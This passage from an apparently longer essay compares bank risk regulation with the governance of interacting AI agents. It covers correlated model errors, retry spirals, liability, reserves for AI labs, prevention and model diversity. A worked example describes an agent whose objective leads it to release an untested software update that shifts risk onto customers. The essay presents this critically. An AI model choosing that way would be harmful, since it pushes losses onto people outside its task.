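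In 2025 Kim and colleagues found more direct evidence that different language models make the same mistakes. They compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, independent wrong guesses would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so buying from several vendors may provide less variety than it appears to. But answering test questions is very different from trading, and a shared mistake moves a market only if many agents act on it at once.

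### Outside finance

Agents that share computing capacity can produce a spiral even when no prices are involved. Suppose an online service can answer 1,000 requests a second and agents normally send it 900. A fault cuts its capacity to 800 for one second, so 100 requests go unanswered. Each agent puts a high priority on finishing its task on time, so it sends three new requests for every one that failed.

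| Second | Requests sent | Capacity | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 800 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 1,000 | 1,400 |

The fault lasts one second, but the overload keeps growing after the service recovers. If each agent sent only one new request for every failure, the service would receive 1,000 requests in second 1 and could answer them all. Sending extra requests is a sensible precaution for each agent because it does not take into account the delay it causes for others.

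Purchasing agents could similarly amplify a shortage of parts. If a supplier cuts output by a tenth and every agent doubles its order to be safe, the shortage becomes much larger than the original cut.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) develops scenarios for an electricity grid in which AI agents trade energy. In one, the agents herd and make energy prices volatile. In another, different kinds of agents interact and produce chaotic prices, so variety does not guarantee stability. A mistake in a decentralised grid run by AI could in principle cause a widespread blackout. The scenarios draw on existing research, but they are not experiments and provide no estimate of how likely these outcomes are.

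In other settings, similar agents could cause widespread harm without a spiral. Nagaraj and Lee describe AI assistants that help hospitals decide which patients to treat first. If the assistants all run on one model and patients arrive with unfamiliar symptoms, many of them may give bad advice at once. But bad advice about one patient does not make another assistant's advice worse. A group of software agents is an intermediate case, because a faulty update can impair all of them and shared passwords can let one compromised agent reach the others.

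| Setting | What the agents share | Do their reactions worsen the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Market prices | Yes, if they sell as prices fall |
| Online services | Computing capacity | Yes, if they send many repeat requests |
| Purchasing | Scarce stock | Yes, if they hoard |
| Software maintenance | Code, tools and passwords | Only if faults spread between agents |
| Hospital triage | A model | Hardly |

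### Risk aversion or similarity

The agents in Nagaraj and Lee's model don't need to be risk-averse. Expected shortfall measures the harm they cause, and none of them is trying to reduce it. Risk-neutral agents with the same faulty model would produce the same floor. Daníelsson and colleagues likewise expect AI systems to behave alike because they measure risk alike, whatever their owners' appetite for risk.

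Risk aversion can worsen or soften a fall in prices, depending on its form and on whether the agent has borrowed. Suppose four agents each hold $100m of shares and the price falls by 10%, which leaves each with $90m of shares. The expected percentage return stays the same.

- A CARA agent, the kind that Thornley and MacAskill propose, wants to hold an amount that does not depend on its wealth.
- An agent with logarithmic utility wants to keep a fixed share of its wealth in the market. One such agent has $200m of its own and no debt, and another has $50m of its own and has borrowed the rest.
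- A risk-neutral agent has $50m of its own and holds as much as its VaR limit allows.

The three risk-averse agents each want to hold an amount proportional to 1/volatility², while the agent under the VaR limit wants to hold an amount proportional to 1/volatility.

| Agent | Trade if measured volatility stays the same | Trade if measured volatility rises by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| CARA | Buys $10.0m | Sells $20.6m |
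| Logarithmic utility, no debt | Buys $5.0m | Sells $24.0m |
| Logarithmic utility, with debt | Sells $10.0m | Sells $34.4m |
| Risk-neutral, VaR limit | Sells $10.0m | Sells $23.3m |

If measured volatility does not change, the risk-averse agents without debt buy and soften the fall in price. The agents with debt sell, including one that is risk-neutral. If measured volatility rises, all four sell. They act together in that case because they share an estimate of volatility, and agents with different models might not all revise their estimates at the same time.

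A lower price may also raise the expected return. In the last column, the CARA agent would not sell if the expected return rose by about 30%, and the indebted agent with logarithmic utility would not sell if it rose by about 62%. The agent at its VaR limit has to sell however cheap the shares become. A strict limit can therefore be more dangerous in a crisis than a built-in dislike of risk. Risk-averse agents are also likely to have borrowed less before the crisis.

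Thornley and MacAskill's proposal would not necessarily make AI agents trade cautiously, since it would make them cautious about their own pay rather than their employer's money. The danger is greater if a developer trains one model to be cautious with clients' money and sells it to thousands of funds. Human investors differ in how much risk they will tolerate, so they sell at different points in a fall. Copies of one model with the same instructions would have the same tolerance, so their caution could lead them all to sell at the same point.

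*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), a preprint with almost the same title as the 2022 paper, proposes a way to tell shared errors from forced selling in real data. It compares the returns of pairs of institutions and calculates:

variance of the difference in returns under stress / variance of the difference in calm periods

If institutions that use AI make the same errors in all conditions, this ratio should stay close to 1. If they are selling to reduce their debts, some will sell faster than others, so the ratio should rise above 1. The preprint reports a ratio of 1.41 for institutions that had not adopted AI.

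The test cannot isolate risk aversion, because cautious agents might make shared errors, sell to reduce debt or do both. Researchers could separate the effects of similarity and risk aversion in a simulated market by comparing agents that share a model with agents that do not, and giving half of each group the kind of risk-averse training that Zhang and colleagues used. If sales clustered among agents that share a model, whether or not they were cautious, similarity would be the main cause. Risk aversion would be the main cause if sales clustered among cautious agents even when their models differed.

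## What regulators changed, and what the counterparts for AI agents would be

Bank supervisors have revised the 1996 rule several times since the 2007 crisis. Some changes give a bank a better measure of its own losses. Others stop it from borrowing more just because markets are calm, or charge it for the danger it poses to other banks. Developers of AI agents could copy most of these changes, but the copies would have many of the same weaknesses. Capital, the remedy supervisors rely on most, may have no counterpart for AI agents.

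### A better measure of own loss

In 2009, the Basel Committee kept the capital charge on current VaR and added a second one on stressed VaR. A bank calculates stressed VaR by applying price movements from a twelve-month period of severe stress, such as 2007–2008, to the portfolio it holds today. Both charges have a multiplier of at least 3.

Suppose the $100m portfolio from the earlier examples would have had a daily volatility of 3% in the stress period.

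| Current daily volatility | Charge under the 1996 rule | Charge with stressed VaR added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $11.0m | $77.2m |
| 1% | $22.1m | $88.3m |
| 2% | $44.2m | $110.4m |

The new charge is much higher and varies less with volatility. If volatility doubles from 1% to 2%, the total rises by 25% instead of 100%. If volatility halves, the total falls by 12.5% instead of 50%, so the bank has less room to expand in a calm market than it did under the old charge. Some of the old problem remains because the penalty for backtesting exceptions raises both multipliers, which is why supervisors still had to grant relief in March 2020.

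In January 2016 the Committee replaced VaR with expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of days (the 97.5% level). The change makes almost no difference when returns are normally distributed, as in the example portfolio, which has a 99% VaR of $2.33m and a 97.5% expected shortfall of $2.34m. But it makes a large difference to the option trade described earlier, in which a bank buys protection against moderate losses and pays for it by selling protection against extreme ones.

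| | Before the trade | After the trade |
|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | $2.33m | $1.50m |
| 97.5% expected shortfall | $2.34m | $2.70m |

The trade cuts the bank's VaR by more than a third but raises its expected shortfall by 15%, so the bank no longer has a regulatory reason to make it. The 2016 rule also sets an assumed selling time for each type of position, from ten days for large-company shares to 120 days for the least liquid credit. The Committee revised the rule in 2019 and estimated that the final version would raise market-risk capital by 22% on average.

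Expected shortfall can still miss a disaster that is rare enough. A 1 in 20,000 chance of losing $50m adds only about $0.1m to it. It is also harder to check against results, because only about six trading days a year fall in the worst 2.5%, and the Committee kept VaR for backtesting. Above all, it still measures only the bank's own loss. In the two-bank example, Bank A's first sale cost Bank B $0.76m, which would not appear in Bank A's expected shortfall at any confidence level.

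The counterpart for an AI agent is an objective that gives more weight to the worst outcomes. In the software example, with amounts in thousands of dollars, the company's 95% expected shortfall was 4 if the agent tested the update on the company's own servers (Keep) and 0.3 if it released the update straight to customers (Shift). At the 97.5% level, the shortfall rises to 8 for Keep and stays at 0.3 for Shift. An agent that minimises a weighted average of its mean loss and its 97.5% expected shortfall would choose Shift if it put a weight of only 1.3% on the shortfall. That is about half the weight needed at the 95% level, so the better measure gives this agent a stronger reason to harm the customers.

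### Market-risk rules in late 2026

The Committee's standards have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. Canada, Japan and Switzerland have adopted the expected-shortfall rule, but the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have repeatedly delayed it.

On 19 March 2026, Federal Reserve staff asked the Board to publish three proposals (*Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, 2026). The main one would revise capital rules for the largest international banks and for firms with significant trading activity. The Board approved the proposals six to one, with Governor Barr dissenting, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The OCC (2026) explained that large banks would make one set of capital calculations instead of two, and that the market-risk part would apply only to banks with significant trading activity.

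Under a US proposal, banks would no longer use their own models for credit or operational risk, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. Market risk would be the main remaining use for such models. The proposal also omits the international output floor for market risk, which stops a bank's modelled capital requirement from falling below a set share of the standard formula's result. The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a model that understates risk, such as the one JPMorgan adopted in 2012.

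Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected final rules before the end of the year, according to *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a report on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) gives no date beyond "shortly". Portfolio reports that the March proposals would lower the largest banks' capital requirements by about 5%, whereas the original 2023 version would have raised them by up to 20%.

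The European Commission has postponed the EU's version twice, most recently to 1 January 2027, so that European banks would not face stricter rules than their American competitors. In November 2025 it consulted on temporary relief from part of the expected increase in capital. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority set the same start date for most of its rules, but gave banks that use their own market-risk models until 1 January 2028.

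So at the start of December 2026, large banks that used their own models in all three places were still calculating market-risk capital from 99% VaR and stressed VaR, nearly eleven years after the Committee chose expected shortfall.

### Limits that do not loosen in calm times

A leverage ratio requires a bank to hold capital equal to at least a fixed share of its total assets and similar exposures, however safe they look. The Basel III minimum is 3%, which allows exposures of about 33 times capital. In the earlier example, a bank with $10m of capital could expand from $200m of assets to $400m when its measured VaR halved. A 3% ratio would have limited it to $333m, and a 5% ratio to $200m.

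The ratio does not tighten when volatility rises, so it does not add to the procyclical effect of risk-based rules, as Danielsson and colleagues point out. But a bank at its limit still has to sell after a loss, as in the sale spiral.

The main objection is that the ratio treats a government bond and a risky loan alike. A bank at its limit has to give up one to hold the other, and the loan usually pays more. US agencies accepted a version of this objection. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025) announced a rule that loosened the ratio for the largest banks, to make low-risk activities such as dealing in government bonds more attractive. According to the ABA Banking Journal, officials estimated that the rule would cut required capital by $13bn, or less than 2%, for the largest banking groups, and by $219bn, or 28%, for their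 main bank subsidiaries. The rule took effect on 1 April 2026.

Which kind of limit is better depends on how much the banks themselves move the market. Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues (2015), in *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle*, simulated a range of rules between a VaR limit and constant leverage. Their bank sets its leverage by the formula:

target leverage = α × (measured variance + a very small constant)ᵇ

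With b at −0.5, this is a VaR rule, and leverage doubles when measured volatility halves. With b at 0, leverage is constant.

The bank trades with an investor who has no debt, buys when the price is below a fixed fundamental value and sells when it is above. Random shocks to this investor's demand come in clusters, so a turbulent month is likely to follow another. This gives the bank a sound reason to cut its leverage when volatility rises, which it lacked in the version of Aymanns and Farmer's model without randomness.

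Aymanns and colleagues kept average leverage at 5.8 under every rule, so each rule supported the same amount of lending for a given amount of capital. They then compared the bank's average loss under each rule in the worst periods of a long simulation.

| Bank's size relative to the debt-free investor | Clustering of outside shocks | Best value of b | Change in leverage when measured volatility halves |
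|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Strong | −0.5 (VaR rule) | Doubles |
| 10% | Weaker | About −0.2 | Rises by about a third |
| 27% | Weaker | About 0 | None |

The tiny bank cannot move the price. All the volatility it measures comes from outside and tends to persist, so past prices are a good guide to future volatility and the VaR rule works as intended. The large bank causes much of the volatility it measures, and when it cuts its leverage in response, it makes the market even more volatile. The first two cases differ in both size and shocks, but the last two differ only in size, so the simulations isolate size as a reason to prefer a steadier limit.

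The simulated bank stands for every investor with a leverage target, so their combined size matters. A thousand small banks that follow the same VaR rule could have the same effect as one large bank. However, the model is crude. Aymanns and colleagues could match the length and depth of the boom and crash around 2008 only with leverage of about 6, while real banks often had about 20.

They also found that the system could carry much more leverage before it became unstable if the bank moved towards its leverage target slowly. Slowing only the reductions in leverage helped too. In practice, a bank can sell slowly only if its lenders and supervisors let it stay above its target for a while.

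Basel III's countercyclical buffer also addresses this problem. National authorities can require banks to hold extra capital, normally up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, when credit is growing fast, and can release it in a downturn. The Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020 so that banks could keep lending. Authorities set the buffer using credit growth and their own judgement, so low volatility does not automatically loosen it.

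A buffer helps only if banks can use it. Danielsson and colleagues illustrate this with the economist Charles Goodhart's story of a traveller who arrives in a town at night and finds one taxi at the station. The driver refuses to take him because a local rule requires a taxi to be at the stand at all times. Danielsson and colleagues suggest that the extra buffer could depend on how fast a bank's assets are growing and how much it relies on short-term debt. Even then, a crisis would tighten traders' VaR limits and increase lenders' collateral demands and margin calls.

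For an AI agent, the counterpart to the leverage ratio is a fixed cap on what it may control, such as its budget or the number of requests it may send. The cap does not rise when the agent judges conditions to be safe. In the online-service example, a one-second fault cut capacity to 800 requests while agents were sending 900, and their repeat requests then overwhelmed the service. If a cap had held them to 700, no request would have failed, but the cap would also have blocked 200 useful requests in every normal second. Such a cap also treats trivial and dangerous actions alike, so an agent with few actions left may drop safety checks first.

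If the agents had reacted more slowly, spreading their 300 repeat requests over ten seconds, the service would have received 930 requests a second and could have answered them all.

### Charges for harm to the system

None of these limits makes a bank pay for the losses it causes others. Capital surcharges on the largest banks come closer to doing so. International standards require a bank whose failure would endanger the financial system to hold extra capital equal to 1% to 3.5% of its risk-weighted assets. The OCC lists the criteria for placing a US banking group in this class: size, connections with other firms, difficulty of replacing its services, complexity and cross-border activity.

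The surcharge makes a large bank less likely to fail and gives it a reason to stay smaller. But the surcharge barely changes if the bank sells into a falling market instead of holding on, so it does not penalize fire sales. Banks can also lower the score used to set the surcharge. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik reported in 2021 that large European banks shrank some activities at the end of the year, when authorities collect the data.

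Economists have tried to measure a bank's contribution to systemic risk more directly. Adrian and Brunnermeier's CoVaR, which they published in final form in 2016, is the VaR of the whole financial system on the condition that one bank is in a particular state. They use the change in it as their measure:

ΔCoVaR = the system's VaR when the bank is in distress − the system's VaR when the bank is in its median state

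"In distress" means the bank's loss equals its own VaR. Suppose returns are normal, the system's weekly volatility is 2%, and two banks have the same VaR. The correlation between the bank's returns and the system's is 0.2 for Bank C and 0.6 for Bank D. At the 99% level, ΔCoVaR is 2.33 × correlation × 2%, or 0.9% for Bank C and 2.8% for Bank D. A VaR rule treats the two banks the same, but a charge on ΔCoVaR would be three times as high for Bank D. Adrian and Brunnermeier found only a loose relationship between a bank's VaR and its ΔCoVaR in real data.

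*Measuring Systemic Risk*, by Acharya, Pedersen, Philippon and Richardson, proposes instead that each bank pay a charge based on its systemic expected shortfall. This is the average amount by which the bank's capital would fall short of its target in a crisis in which the banking system as a whole is short of capital. Suppose a bank has $200m of assets and a capital target of 8%, or $16m, and would have $9m of capital left in such a crisis. Its systemic expected shortfall is $7m. If the chance of a crisis is 2% each year, and each missing dollar of capital costs society a dollar, the bank should pay $140,000 a year. The charge rises if the bank borrows more or buys assets that do badly when other banks are in trouble, so the bank has a reason to avoid both.

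Both measures depend on rare events. Danielsson and colleagues count fewer than a dozen episodes of extreme international turmoil in about fifty years, each with its own causes. They cite tests in which models of systemic risk proved highly unreliable. A charge that depends on recent market prices may also be lowest just before a crisis, as VaR was. Adrian and Brunnermeier therefore built a forward-looking version of ΔCoVaR, using characteristics such as leverage and size. They report that its value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR during the crisis.

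Neither measure establishes cause. Bank D may move with the system because it drags other banks down, because they drag it down, or because they all own the same bonds. Supervisors have instead based the surcharge on balance-sheet scores, which are cruder but do not swing with the market.

### Making agents count outside losses

The closest counterpart for AI agents is to include losses that fall on outsiders in the agent's objective. That settles the choice between Keep and Shift, but someone has to estimate the customers' loss before the agent acts.

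It is not obvious who could do this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain that runs from the developer who trains a model, through the deployers who adapt it, to the user who sets it to work and the people its actions affect. The developer knows the model's limitations but not how it will eventually be used, and the user, who knows the use, may know little about the limitations. Commercial secrecy keeps some of this knowledge from being shared. Some risks arise from interactions between several firms' components, so nobody knows about them in advance. The people who suffer the loss know most about its size, but only afterwards, and they have no part in the design.

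Liability law gathers that knowledge after the fact. Suppose the company has to compensate its customers in full when an update fails and they bring a successful claim. The agent can then include the expected claims in its forecast of the company's own losses. Under Shift, there is a 2% chance of a failure that costs customers 50. If a fraction p of such failures leads to payment, the company's 95% expected shortfall is:

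0.3 + p × (2% × 50) / 5% = 0.3 + 20p

This exceeds Keep's figure of 4 when p is above 18.5%. An agent that minimises expected shortfall will therefore keep the risk if customers recover their losses in about one failure in five. Because the agent is risk-averse, the prospect of liability can protect customers even when liability is enforced unreliably.

Many harms may not meet even this standard. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for agents and machines usually depends on whether somebody could have foreseen the risk and taken precautions, and an autonomous system may act in ways that nobody foresaw. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive removes the need to prove fault, and it covers software, including AI systems, that suppliers place on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim under it, and only for certain harms, such as injury, damage to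 property and the loss of data they do not use for work. A small business that lost its customer records would have to rely on other law.

Insurance can strengthen or cancel the effect of liability. If the company pays a flat premium for full cover, customers' claims don't add to its costs, and the agent has as much reason to shift the risk as it had without liability. If the insurer instead adds 1 to the premium whenever the agent releases an untested update, Shift costs the company 1.3 for certain. That is still less than Keep's expected shortfall of 4, so an agent that considers only the shortfall would choose Shift, even though the company would then pay the full average cost of the harm. A risk-neutral agent, or one that puts a weight of less than about 29% on the shortfall, would choose Keep. The insurer also has to know what the agent does, so it takes over much of the work of measuring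 outside harm.

### Reserves for AI laboratories

Some proposals would apply bank capital rules to AI developers, which would hold reserves in proportion to the danger of their models. On one illustrative scale, the reserve would be 1% to 3% of revenue for a narrow model with verified outputs, and 20% to 35% or more for an autonomous model whose reasoning nobody can check. A developer with $10bn of revenue from the second kind of model would have to set aside at least $2bn, so its shareholders would press it to make the model safer or easier to verify.

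A reserve is attractive because the laboratory has to set money aside before any harm occurs. A laboratory that expects a fine or a lawsuit in ten years may not save for it. If the damages are larger than the company can pay, limited liability protects its owners from the excess, as it does a bank's owners, but a reserve increases the amount they could lose.

But revenue is a poor measure of possible harm, since a free model can be as dangerous as an expensive one. The weights would also be much harder to check than a bank's VaR. A bank produces about 250 trading results a year, and the backtest still often fails to identify a weak VaR model. Serious failures of AI systems are too rare and varied for such a test, so the reserve would depend on safety evaluations that laboratories have a strong incentive to pass. If supervisors lowered the weights after a few years without a serious failure,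 the rule would loosen in calm times, as VaR does.

A deeper problem is what the reserve could pay for. Capital protects depositors because a bank's losses are in money, and money from any source makes them good. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the harm AI agents cause has no analogue of capital. They begin with the formula that banks use for loans:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost × amount lent

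Their version for an agent is:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius is how much the action can affect. An agent with a 0.1% chance of sending a wrong instruction that costs each of 10,000 customers $500 has an expected harm of $5,000. A bank would next work out how much capital to hold. Nagaraj and Lee instead ask which combinations of safeguards would make the agent acceptable, and their measure of risk is the set of those combinations rather than a sum of money. For a database agent, the set might include both read-only access with few other controls and permission to edit records with backups and human approval.

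A reserve can compensate customers for a wrong instruction and give a laboratory's owners a reason to prevent one, but it cannot undo a death or the leak of a private message. For irreversible harms like these, a reserve is useful only as an incentive for prevention, and its effect depends on risk weights that nobody can yet calculate reliably.

### Preventing irreversible harm

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that nothing can substitute for preventing irreversible harm. No amount of spending on detecting the harm or on ways to undo it will bring the risk within a strict limit.

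Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a year and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing irreversible damage. The probability of at least one such action is about 9.5%. A monitor that detects 99% of these actions a second after they happen does not change this probability. Removing the agent's access to nine-tenths of the dangerous actions lowers it to about 1%.

The proof assumes that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption, so how much the proof matters depends on how many harmful actions fit it. A company can hold a payment for an hour, keep deleted files for a month or require a person to approve a message before it goes out. Each measure turns an irreversible action into one that somebody can still stop. Such delays are much harder to impose when an agent publishes stolen data or trades in a fast market.

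Nagaraj and Lee give further reasons to prefer prevention when somebody is attacking the system. In their model, an attacker with a fixed amount of effort responds to better detection by concentrating on the harms that detection cannot stop. Detection also becomes less useful as attackers become more capable, so the defender has to keep improving it. Deleting a dangerous function prevents its misuse however capable the attacker becomes.

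Removing a function also removes the useful work it did. Blocking an agent from sending money keeps it from stealing that money, but also from paying suppliers. Companies will also tend to do too little prevention, because much of the benefit goes to others. Nagaraj and Lee find that when a fault can spread between agents, each operator underinvests in prevention, and the shortfall grows with how far its own faults could spread. This is the same externality as in a fire sale, and they see it as the case for regulating the whole population of agents.

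### Testing populations and using different models

Supervisors run stress tests to find out how much capital banks would lose in a severe recession or market crash. The Federal Reserve applies a common scenario to the largest US banks. On 30 September 2026, it completed changes that make its test more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile (Federal Reserve, 2026). Transparency lets outsiders find mistakes in the test, but it also helps banks choose positions that show small losses in it. These tests mostly estimate each bank's losses in a given scenario, not how far the banks' own reactions would worsen it.

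Developers can test reactions more directly because they can run many copies of an agent together. Testing agents one at a time would miss the overload in the online service, since one agent sending three repeat requests adds almost nothing to a service with room for 1,000. Developers could instead test one agent, then ten, a hundred and a thousand, applying the same fault each time. If the number of failures per agent rises with the size of the group, the agents are amplifying the fault. Developers could also make one agent misbehave and measure how much harm the others then do. This would be a version of ΔCoVaR that establishes cause, which supervisors cannot get from market data.

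Such tests have drawbacks besides the computing time they take. The agents that will meet in practice come from different companies, and those companies may not want to share their agents for testing. A simulated market may also leave out the investors who would buy in a real fall, or the lenders who would withdraw. An agent that passes may behave differently after its next update, so operators would have to repeat the test.

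Tests can reveal a shared weakness but do not remove it. Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting how far agents depend on any one foundation model before problems occur. In their basic example, every agent uses one model with a 3% chance of a fault, and the average harm per agent in the worst 5% of outcomes is 0.75. The table shows the effect of dividing the agents equally among several models whose faults are independent and equally likely.

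| Number of models | Chance that at least one has a fault | Average harm per agent in the worst 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 11.5% | 0.43 |

With more models, faults are more frequent, but each affects fewer agents. The average harm over all outcomes stays at 0.18, so diversity helps only if one large failure is worse than several small ones. That is likely when a large failure would overwhelm the people or services needed to repair it. An attacker who finds one flaw also gains less when the models are diverse.

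Using several models does more harm on average if the alternatives are less reliable. With two models, one of which has a 6% chance of a fault, average harm rises from 0.18 to 0.195, while harm in the worst outcomes is about 0.67, still below the 0.75 for a single model. Each operator would still prefer the more reliable model, so a regulator that wanted diversity would have to require it or charge for concentration. A surcharge that rose with a model's market share would resemble the one on large banks.

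The calculation also assumes that faults are independent. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often give the same wrong answers, which suggests that real faults are not independent. A regulator that only counted suppliers could therefore overestimate the protection they provide. It would need to test whether the models fail on the same inputs, and repeat the test as developers copy one another's methods and train on similar data.
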